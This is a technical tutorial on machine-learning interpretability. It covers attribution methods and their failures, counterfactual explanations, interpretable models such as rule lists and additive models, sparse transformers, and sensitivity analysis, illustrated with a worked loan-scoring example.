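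The method needs a score that varies smoothly. For the loan model, we can use the formula $0.5 - 0.3l + 0.6il$, where $i$ is 1 for a high income and $l$ is 1 for an existing loan. It matches all four scores. From a baseline of low income and no loan, the method assigns 0.3 to Ana's income and 0 to her loan. These are also the Shapley values for that baseline, but the path from the baseline to Ana includes inputs no real applicant could have, such as half a loan.

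Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line between these points, $x_1$ is always smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values give each input half, because neither can raise the minimum alone. They call a preference between these answers somewhat subjective. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that paths other than the straight line also give complete attributions, though they may treat interchangeable features differently.

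Because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero when the baseline is a black image, even if the network recognized the object by its black parts.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have led to a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use the example of an applicant whom a lender refused because their annual income was £30,000, and whom it would have accepted at £45,000. Finding such an explanation means solving

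$$\min_{x^*} \; d(x, x^*) \quad \text{such that} \quad b(x^*) = y^*,$$

where $d$ is a distance and $y^*$ is the desired output. "Why" means what would have had to be different.

Ben has two counterfactuals with a single change. He would be approved if he had a high income or if he had no existing loan. Paying off the loan would be enough, even though his Shapley values make it look like a minor factor. For Ana, only a lower income would reverse the decision.

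Anyone who can query the model can check a counterfactual with one query, without a surrogate. Counterfactuals therefore fit awkwardly into the survey's definition of outcome explanation, which requires an interpretable local predictor. Wachter and colleagues say their proposal falls outside earlier taxonomies of explanation. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and thought none of these required access to the model's internal logic.

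The distance between a case and its counterfactual is hard to define. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that features rarely share a meaningful scale, so the data don't determine whether a £5,000 rise in income is a smaller change than paying off a loan. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, since the smallest change may not be one they can make. A counterfactual also holds every other feature fixed, but a higher salary may come with a new job, and the model may count a short time in a job against the applicant. If several counterfactuals are available, a lender can disclose whichever suits it best.

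### How these explanations fail

LIME and most versions of SHAP query the model on artificial inputs, and a dishonest company can exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to tell real records from the artificial ones that these methods generate. They used it to build a model that decided by a sensitive feature, such as race, when a record looked real and by a harmless feature when it looked artificial. They tested this approach on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German credit applicants. The models discriminated against real people, but the explanations mostly pointed to the harmless features. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME.

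One defence is to query the model only on realistic inputs, which the attacker's classifier cannot easily pick out. But methods that respect correlations between features can give credit to features the model never uses. The attack also requires a company that sets out to deceive, so it matters much more to an outside auditor than to a lender checking its own model.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that explanations can mislead even when no one intends them to. A saliency map is a heatmap of the pixels that supposedly mattered to a network. They replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, which should completely change any explanation of what the network learned. Maps from plain gradients did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular variant, hardly changed when the upper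 layers were random. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorized the training images, with over 95% accuracy, but could only guess on new ones. Some methods still produced maps that outlined the objects, though such maps mainly show where the edges in the picture are.

Integrated gradients also seemed to do badly, because its maps for random networks still looked like the input. Sundararajan and Taly replied in the same year that the comparison had ignored the sign of the attributions and had included black pixels, which get zero whatever the network does. Once they corrected for both, the maps for trained and random networks were uncorrelated. The numerical comparison then no longer counts against the method, but someone looking at a map may still see a convincing picture of the object and trust it.

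The most general objection is mathematical. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) consider methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear means that if one model is a weighted sum of others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, a condition neural networks easily satisfy, someone using the attributions to infer how the model behaves near the input may do no better than random guessing.

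A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the score is 0.5 at a baseline income of £20,000 and 0.8 at the applicant's income of £50,000. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.3, the difference between the two scores. In one model, the score rises steadily with income, including past £50,000. In another, it peaks at 0.9 at £45,000 and is still falling at £50,000. A small pay rise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second, but the attribution is 0.3 in both cases.

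The theorems do not cover plain gradients or LIME, which are not complete. They also concern what can happen across a rich class of models, so they don't show that attributions are uninformative for every model people train. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then testing it directly by querying the model repeatedly. This seems clearly right for a question like "would a small pay rise help?", which two queries can answer as well as any attribution method could.

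### Where attribution works

Attribution does better when the question is which inputs the model relies on compared with a baseline. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, tested this by deleting features. They ranked each input's features by attribution, then compared the model's accuracy when they kept the top-ranked features with its accuracy when they kept the bottom-ranked ones. A score near 1 means that the ranking separates useful features from useless ones almost perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't separate them at all. These are the scores for networks with a standard activation function:

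| Method | Bank loans | Handwritten digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Gradient times input | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| SHAP | 0.55 | Too slow | Too slow |
| LIME, raw coefficients | −0.21 | −0.50 | Too slow |
| LIME, coefficients times input | 0.57 | 0.39 | Too slow |

Integrated gradients was the best or close to the best in most settings, but another method beat it 0.91 to 0.83 on photographs when the network used a different activation function. On the loan data, integrated gradients took 0.11 seconds, while SHAP took almost 29 minutes. LIME's raw coefficients failed because they are slopes. If a feature raises the score but an applicant has less of it than average, it counts against that applicant, and the slope alone doesn't show this.

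These results are compatible with the impossibility theorems. Oliva and Lago-Fernández deleted features from the loan and digit data by setting them to zero, which was also the baseline for integrated gradients, so the test measured the same effect that the method is designed to estimate. Sundararajan and colleagues had also warned that a network's score may drop in a deletion test because the network has never seen images with pixels missing. It therefore helps that Oliva and Lago-Fernández also compared attributions with human judgements. In a network that classified film reviews, the words that integrated gradients ranked highly tended to be ones that people had rated as positive, with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.58 to 0.61 for the other methods.

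Attributions have also helped people find faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. There was no comparison group, so some of that change may come from taking a second look. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that a chemistry network gave identical attributions to atoms with different neighbours, and traced this to a flaw in the network's design. In both cases the attribution only had to suggest a possible fault, which people could then confirm by other means.

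### Three checks before relying on an explanation

1. **Baseline.** Find out what the explanation compares the input with, and try at least one other sensible reference. If the ranking of features changes, as it did for Ana, report the reference along with the result.
2. **Stability.** Run the method again with new random samples, and on slightly altered inputs. Bodria and colleagues describe a measure for the latter, which is the largest change in the explanation divided by the change in the input, over a neighbourhood of similar cases.
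3. **Intervention.** Change the feature in the actual input and query the model. Without her loan, Ana's score would fall by 0.3, four times its Shapley value of 0.075. The Shapley value isn't a mistake, but anyone who used it to predict the effect of paying off the loan would be badly wrong.

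## Designing a model that needs no separate explanation

A lender that has not yet trained a black box can avoid many of the problems above by training a model that its staff can read. This is the transparent design problem, in which the model is its own explanation. The model can still be inaccurate or too large to read.

Suppose the lender has only its records of past borrowers. The four kinds of borrower are equally common, and the share that repaid in each group equals the group's score in the earlier table: 20% among those with a low income and an existing loan, 80% among those with a high income and an existing loan, and 50% in each of the two groups without a loan.

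### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules read from the top. The first rule that applies gives the answer, and if none applies, the list gives a default answer. If the lender wants to approve every group in which at least half repay, one rule is enough: refuse applicants who have a low income and an existing loan, and otherwise approve.

With dozens of features, it is much harder to find a good short list. Most programs pick the best next condition at each step and never reconsider it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, complains that such programs might use 200 conditions where 5 would be as accurate. The alternative is to search for the rule list $f$ that minimizes

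$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i) \neq \hat{y}_i] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f),$$

where the first term is the share of the $n$ training cases that $f$ gets wrong and the size is the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. In the loan records, predicting that everybody repays is wrong for 50% of borrowers, and the one-rule list is wrong for 35%. The rule is therefore worth including if $\lambda$ is below 0.15.

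Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, solve this problem with an algorithm called CORELS:

1. Collect the conditions that rules may use, such as "male and aged 18 to 20".
2. Build lists from the top, one rule at a time.
3. For each unfinished list, calculate a limit on how good any completion of it could be. Later rules cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones, and every rule has already cost $\lambda$.
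4. If that limit is no better than the best complete list so far, discard the unfinished list and every list that begins with it.
5. If several unfinished lists cover the same cases with the same rules in a different order, continue only with the most accurate.
6. Stop when no lists remain to examine.

CORELS produces a rule list that is provably the best for the training data, given the permitted conditions. With hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, it usually found the best list within seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes.

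A list of three rules learned from records of offenders in Florida predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On these records, the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used by American courts that combines more than 130 factors in a secret formula.

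The proof of optimality covers only the training data. On new cases, CORELS lists were at least as accurate as the models from older tree-learning programs. Guidotti and colleagues point out that one cannot interpret a rule in an ordered list without the rules above it. All three Florida rules predict an arrest, so their order doesn't affect the prediction. In a list with mixed predictions, order can matter, because the tenth rule applies only to people who meet none of the first nine conditions.

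### Additive models with pairwise terms

The lender may also want a probability of repayment, which an additive model can estimate by starting from a baseline and adding one contribution for each feature. Each contribution can be any function of its feature alone, so a reader can plot it as a curve. For the loan records, the best additive model is the same as the linear surrogate of the loan model. It predicts 0.35 for a low income and 0.65 for a high one, regardless of existing loans, and is off by 0.15 for every group.

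A pairwise term solves this problem by letting two features contribute jointly:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the baseline, and $g$ sets the scale on which the model adds things up, which for yes/no outcomes is usually the logarithm of the odds. The loan example adds probabilities directly:

| Income | Existing loan | Baseline | Income term | Loan term | Pairwise term | Prediction |
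|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0 | +0.15 | 0.5 |
| Low | Yes | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.2 |
| High | No | 0.5 | +0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.5 |
| High | Yes | 0.5 | +0.15 | 0 | +0.15 | 0.8 |

The model is now exact, but a reader has to look at all of its terms. Someone who looked only at the loan term would conclude that existing loans don't matter.

The explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released as part of *InterpretML*, a free software package, is a popular model of this kind. Training it takes five steps:

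1. Start with the baseline prediction.
2. Fit a very small decision tree to the current errors, using only the first feature. Add a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve.
3. Do the same for every other feature, then go round again, up to thousands of times. Because each step is tiny, the order of the features hardly matters.
4. Rank all pairs of features by how well they account for the remaining errors, and add terms for the best few.
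5. Repeat the process on random samples of the data and average the results. The spread between samples shows how certain each curve is.

To make a prediction, an explainable boosting machine looks up each feature's contribution in a table and adds the contributions together. This makes it very fast to use, although it is slower to train than similar methods. Nori and colleagues compared it with four other methods on five datasets, using AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It came first or tied for first on four datasets and was 0.006 behind the leader on the fifth. But all the models used their default settings, and better settings would probably have helped one of the black boxes, which scored only 0.685 on the fifth dataset, where logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.979.

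The restriction to pairs keeps the model readable because a reader can view a pairwise term as a heatmap. *InterpretML*'s method can also include terms for three features, but *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that global explanations don't display them. The charts would therefore show only part of a model that relied on such terms.

A visible curve may also make no sense to an expert. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) therefore proposes training the most accurate model first and then letting experts remove or add terms, even if this reduces its accuracy.

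### The asthma finding

The best-known argument for readable models comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a rule-learning program trained on the same patients learned a rule that those with asthma were less likely to die.

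The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home. The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but they didn't know what else it had learned, so they chose logistic regression instead.

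Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to this problem with an additive model. They used records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died, and a second dataset of about 297,000 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. These were the AUCs:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
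| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairwise terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The pneumonia model had one term for each of its 46 features and ten pairwise terms. Its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did its terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the earlier study had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease, but nobody knew because the rule-learning program had found no rules about them.

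An expert can repair such a model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training data, so deleting one doesn't bias the model's predictions overall. An expert who redraws the term has to use medical knowledge to decide how far asthma should raise the risk, because the data contain too few asthmatics who went without intensive care to estimate it.

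The model for returning patients was much harder to read because it had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues did not try to present them all. They explained its predictions for three patients by listing the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. The numbers in those explanations were exact, but nobody had read the whole model, so a harmful term could have gone unnoticed, as the chest pain pattern did in the 1990s.

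### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Besides the objection that surrogates are unfaithful, Rudin gives several practical reasons for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. A judge who uses COMPAS may not know that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and so cannot tell whether to adjust for it. Mistakes in data entry are also more likely when a model needs more data. With 130 factors and a 1% chance of a typing error in each, about 73% of forms would contain at least one. (Rudin adds that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.)

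For data whose features have a clear meaning, such as age or number of prior offences, Rudin disputes the usual objection that black boxes are more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved performance far more than the choice of algorithm did. The organizers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as the black boxes, and that an additive model she had helped build won one of the prizes.

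She also offers a more general argument, which concerns the Rashomon set. This is the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

$$R(\epsilon) = \{f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\},$$

where $L$ is the error rate, $f^*$ is the best model and $\epsilon$ is the loss of accuracy we are willing to accept. A finite dataset often cannot distinguish between many different models. If the Rashomon set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably contains a simple model too. As evidence that such sets are often large, she points out that very different algorithms tend to perform similarly on the same data.

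The loan records show how this can happen. Any rule that refuses applicants with a low income and a loan, and approves those with a high income and a loan, correctly predicts repayment for 65% of borrowers, which is the best any rule can do. Among borrowers without a loan, half repay at each income level, so the lender can approve or refuse either group without changing the accuracy. This gives four equally accurate rules, and the simplest approves applicants only if their income is high. The lender can use this rule without losing accuracy, but it refuses everyone with a low income and no loan, whom the earlier rule approves.

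Rudin presents the Rashomon argument as a theory, and it seems too weak to establish in advance that a particular task has a simple, accurate model. A large set of accurate models may contain only complicated ones. For example, many neural networks can recognize a bird, but no short list of rules about individual pixels will. The argument does give a good reason to look for a simple model before using a black box. Rudin proposes a legal ban on using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

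Advice to industry now often takes a similar position. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) recommends interpretable models over explanations added afterwards "whenever performance requirements allow", but it also includes a chart of the trade-off between interpretability and performance. Rudin had criticized an earlier chart of this kind because it was not based on data. The paper also compares a hypothetical diagnostic tool that gives no reasons and errs in 2% of cases with a doctor who can explain each diagnosis but errs in 15%. Ramachandram and colleagues expect most people to hesitate before trusting the tool. But choosing the doctor would mean 13 more errors per 100 patients, and with a gap that large, the case for insisting on an interpretable method is weak.

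Interpretable models can also take more work to build. Rudin accepts that finding them is often computationally hard and requires people who know the subject, but thinks a flawed model is worse when the stakes are high. Sometimes a black box can help with the search, as neural networks did for Craven and Shavlik's decision trees. A lender could train a network, fit a small tree to it, and then make decisions with the tree. The lender would then judge the tree by its accuracy rather than its fidelity to the network.

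### Do people notice a clear model's mistakes?

The asthma finding suggests that people who can read a model will notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some could see the model's coefficients.

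In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who saw the coefficients were less likely to correct these mistakes. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results.

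The other two experiments suggest why. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of the clear model almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients overloaded people with information and kept them from noticing the unusual apartments.

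The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, so the results may not apply to doctors or loan officers. The results also don't contradict the pneumonia study, in which experts examined the model before any hospital used it. Clear models seem to help people who check a model in advance more than people who judge one prediction after another. For people judging individual predictions, a warning about unusual cases may help more than seeing the coefficients.

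### Deep networks with transparent parts

Rule lists and additive models don't suit photographs, because individual pixels mean nothing to a reader. Designers of deep networks therefore usually make only some parts of the network transparent.

Prototype networks build the explanation into the model by comparing each input with examples. Rudin describes one that she developed with Chen, Li and colleagues to recognize bird species in photographs. During training, its final layers select parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, the network measures how closely its parts resemble each prototype. It multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds up the results for each species, and predicts the species with the highest total.

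A reader can see the prototypes, similarities and weights that determine the answer, but an ordinary deep network still computes the similarities. If it matches two birds' heads, the reader cannot tell whether the match is due to colour, shape or lighting. Rudin reports that prototype networks are harder to train than ordinary networks but have been about as accurate as the ones they were built from.

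Concept bottleneck models use named concepts instead of examples. Koh and colleagues introduced them in 2020 and tested them on knee X-rays and photographs of 200 bird species. For an X-ray, the network first estimates concepts that doctors use, such as whether there are bone spurs. A second, usually simple, model then uses only those estimates to predict how severe the arthritis is. If the network wrongly detects a bone spur, a doctor can correct the estimate and get a new prediction.

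Only the second stage is transparent, because the network that recognizes bone spurs remains a black box. Somebody also has to label the concepts in the training data, and the model loses accuracy if the list of concepts omits something important. In Koh and colleagues' tests, accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks on the X-rays and somewhat lower on the birds. Also, if the first stage outputs 0.83 for a bone spur rather than "yes", the exact number may reflect something else in the image, and the second stage can learn to use it. Rounding every estimate to yes or no prevents most of this, but may reduce accuracy.

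### Language models with few connections

A more ambitious approach is to make the network's own calculations readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small language models trained on Python code. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and its weights are the numbers that determine how strongly its parts affect one another. Nearly all the weights in an ordinary, or dense, model are non-zero. Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, and gradually reduced the number they kept. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero.

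They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest set of connected parts, or circuit, that could still do it with every other part frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on its task.

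The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

A second circuit tracks whether one list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model leave out a closing bracket. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure before seeing it is stronger evidence for the explanation than a plausible description of the circuit.

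These models are only partly transparent. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and took about a day to work out each one by hand. The parts they studied in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Someone therefore still has to extract explanations after training, one behaviour at a time.

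*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether people can explain single weights without starting from a task. It tests a dense model with 70 million parameters, a pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and one of Gao and colleagues' models. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in the sparse models passed the paper's checks, a far larger share than in the dense models.

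The main obstacle is the computing power that sparse models need, which is 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce models that rival the most capable ones, but they hope to build a sparse model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and study it for patterns that larger models might share. They also accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, even unlimited computing power would not make such models readable.

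## Inspecting a model by sensitivity analysis

A lender that keeps its black box may only want to know how much a particular feature matters, without needing a copy of the model or a reason for each decision. This is a model inspection problem, and a common way to solve it is sensitivity analysis, which measures how a model's output changes as its inputs vary. Engineers and environmental scientists have long used it to study their simulations.

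"How much does income matter?" has no answer until the analyst has made five choices:

1. Choose the output. It could be the loan model's score, its decision, or the share of women it approves.
2. Choose which inputs to vary, and whether to treat related ones as a group.
3. Choose the range of values, and how often each value should occur.
4. Vary the inputs one at a time or jointly. A one-at-a-time test also needs a starting point.
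5. Choose a number that summarizes the changes, such as the largest change or the variance.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre advises analysts to choose an output that leads to conclusions about the question put to the model, rather than about the model itself. A loan applicant cares about the decision, so a feature that moves the score from 0.5 to 0.8 without changing the decision matters little to them, but the lender's risk department may care about the score.

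### One feature at a time

The simplest test starts from one case and changes a single feature. In the loan model, an applicant with a low income and no existing loan scores 0.5. Raising their income doesn't change the score, while adding a loan lowers it to 0.2. Lowering the income of a high-income applicant with no loan doesn't change the score either. An analyst who started from either applicant would conclude that income is irrelevant. But for an applicant who has a loan, switching between low and high income moves the score by 0.6, the largest effect of any single change in this model.

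Cortez and Embrechts (2011), in *Opening Black Box Data Mining Models Using Sensitivity Analysis*, describe a standard version of this test. The analyst sets every feature to its average, then moves one feature through $L$ evenly spaced values, from the smallest in the data to the largest, and records the outputs $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_L$. Three measures summarize them:

$$\text{range} = \max_j \hat{y}_j - \min_j \hat{y}_j, \qquad \text{gradient} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{j=2}^{L} |\hat{y}_j - \hat{y}_{j-1}|, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{j=1}^{L} (\hat{y}_j - \bar{y})^2,$$

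where $\bar{y}$ is the average of the outputs. Dividing a feature's measure by the sum over all features gives its relative importance. The gradient here is the average step between neighbouring values, unlike the derivative at one input that saliency maps use.

The measures can give different results. If the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 1 for one feature and 0, 1, 0, 1 for another, both have a range of 1 and a variance of 0.33. The gradient is 0.33 for the first feature and 1 for the second, because it is the average absolute change between consecutive outputs.

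A single number hides the shape of the response, so Cortez and Embrechts also plot the outputs against the feature's values. They call this a variable effect characteristic curve. For a model that predicted whether a Portuguese white wine was very good, the curve for acidity (pH) was nonlinear, and the predicted probability rose most between 3.4 and 3.5. They drew a histogram of the wines' pH values behind the curve, which lets a reader see which parts of it rest on few wines. When only one feature varies, the curve describes a single baseline wine. (The next section covers curves that average over the data instead.)

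The most important feature also differed between tasks. pH ranked first, with 19% of the total importance, when the model predicted whether a wine was very good, but sulphates ranked first when another model predicted the wine's grade. The two analyses also used different baselines, so the change of task may not fully explain the difference.

### A test with known answers

Cortez and Embrechts checked the method on synthetic data with three inputs. One input had about 70% of the effect on the output, another had the rest, and the third had none. When a model predicted the output as a number, the one-at-a-time test ranked the inputs correctly under all three measures. They then divided the output into three classes and had models predict the class. In eleven of twelve results, the test ranked the weaker input above the stronger one, and in the other it ranked them equally.

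The classes probably cause this. Varying either input from the average case can move the output through all three classes, so the test no longer detects that one input moves it much further than the other.

Varying all three inputs together gave the right ranking in 14 of 18 results, including all six for numerical outputs. But this test used twelve values per input instead of six, so joint variation may not fully explain the result. In one of the failures, the input with no effect received 30% of the importance.

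Varying features jointly also takes many queries. The wine data have eleven features, and with six values for each, a full grid has $6^{11}$ combinations, or about 363 million. Cortez and Embrechts therefore tested the features one at a time, which takes 66 queries, and then varied the most influential one, sulphates, together with each of the others. Alcohol and pH interacted with it most. This method takes far less computation, but it cannot detect an interaction between two features if neither is sulphates. Someone who screened the loan model this way, starting from an applicant without a loan, could drop income before testing it together with the loan.

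### Quantitative Input Influence

An alternative to a single baseline is to start from real people. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, replace one feature with a random value from the population and leave the others alone. If $Q$ is the quantity of interest, the influence of feature $i$ is

$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i),$$

where $X$ stands for the original cases and $X_{-i}U_i$ for the same cases with feature $i$ replaced. $Q$ can be one person's chance of approval, the approval rate of a group, or the gap between two groups.

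One example is a removal company whose hiring software takes applicants' gender and lifting ability as inputs. The software accepts 20% of the women. If randomly replacing their gender leaves this rate unchanged, but randomly replacing their lifting ability raises it, the software relies on lifting ability. This matters legally because the company may be able to defend a strength requirement as a business necessity.

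The correlation between a feature and a model's predictions does not show whether the model uses that feature. Datta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict income from census records, with and without gender among the inputs. For logistic regression, the correlation between gender and the prediction was 0.218 when gender was an input and 0.215 when it was not. Gender's influence was 0.036 in the first case and zero in the second, because a feature that is not an input cannot influence the model's predictions.

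A model can discriminate even when a protected attribute such as sex has zero influence on its predictions, because it may use a proxy for that attribute. In one census classifier, marital status had more influence than sex on the gap in predictions between men and women. The measure can identify which proxy produces the gap, but people have to decide whether using that proxy is acceptable.

Changing one feature at a time still misses some effects. The loan model approves an applicant with a high income and no loan, and would still approve them if only one of these features changed. Each feature alone therefore has zero influence on the decision, although changing both would lead to a refusal. For more than half of 19,537 people in the census data, Datta and colleagues found that no single feature had any influence on the outcome.

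Their solution is to replace sets of features together and then use Shapley values to divide the joint influence. If we replace both of this applicant's features at random, one draw in four leads to a refusal. The joint influence is 0.25, and each feature gets half, 0.125.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices summarize a model's behaviour over the whole population. They take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol and divide the variance of the output, $\text{Var}(Y)$, among the inputs. Each input $X_i$ has two indices:

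$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\text{Var}(Y)}, \qquad T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\text{Var}(Y)}.$$

The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the variance that $X_i$ accounts for on its own. To calculate it, we average the output over all the other inputs for each value of $X_i$, then see how much those averages vary. The total index $T_i$ is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when we know all the inputs except $X_i$, written $X_{\sim i}$. It includes the effect of $X_i$ on its own and every interaction involving it. If the inputs are independent, the difference $T_i - S_i$ comes entirely from interactions.

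The loan model's four scores are 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their average is 0.5, and two of them differ from it by 0.3, so the variance is $(0.09 + 0.09)/4 = 0.045$. The average score is 0.35 for a low income and 0.65 for a high one. The variance of these two averages, 0.0225, is the part due to income alone. The average is 0.5 with or without a loan, so the loan contributes nothing on its own. The remaining 0.0225 comes from the interaction between income and the loan.

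| Feature | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.0225 / 0.045 = 0.5 | 0.045 / 0.045 = 1.0 |
| Existing loan | 0 / 0.045 = 0 | 0.0225 / 0.045 = 0.5 |

The one-at-a-time test, run from an applicant without a loan, showed that income has no effect but having a loan does. The first-order indices seem to show the opposite, but both results are correct. Income affects the model's output only for applicants with a loan, so varying it for an applicant without one changes nothing. A loan has opposite effects at the two income levels, and these cancel in the average, as they did in the linear surrogate. The total indices detect both features because they don't average opposite effects together. They add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both.

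Total indices have a close connection to one-at-a-time tests. To estimate one:

1. Draw a random applicant and query the model.
2. Draw a new value for one feature, keep the rest, and query the model again.
3. Square the difference between the two outputs.
4. Repeat many times. If the features are independent, half the average of these squares, divided by the output's variance, is the total index.

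This is a one-at-a-time test that starts from random applicants instead of a fixed baseline. A standard method for estimating both indices for $d$ features needs about $N(d+2)$ queries, where $N$ is the number of random starting points. For eleven wine features and 1,000 starting points, that is about 13,000 queries, far fewer than the full grid requires.

### How the choices change the result

Each row below is a correct measurement of the loan model's score, and between them they support almost any ranking of its two features.

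| Measurement | Income | Existing loan |
|---|---|---|
| Size of change, starting from a low income and no loan | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average change, counting rises and falls with opposite signs | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average size of change, ignoring signs | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| First-order Sobol index | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total Sobol index | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The third and fifth rows differ because the total index squares the changes, which gives more weight to occasional large ones. Income makes a difference of 0.6 half the time and none otherwise, while a loan always makes a difference of 0.3.

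If we instead analyse the decision, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, income and loan each have a first-order index of one third and a total index of two thirds.

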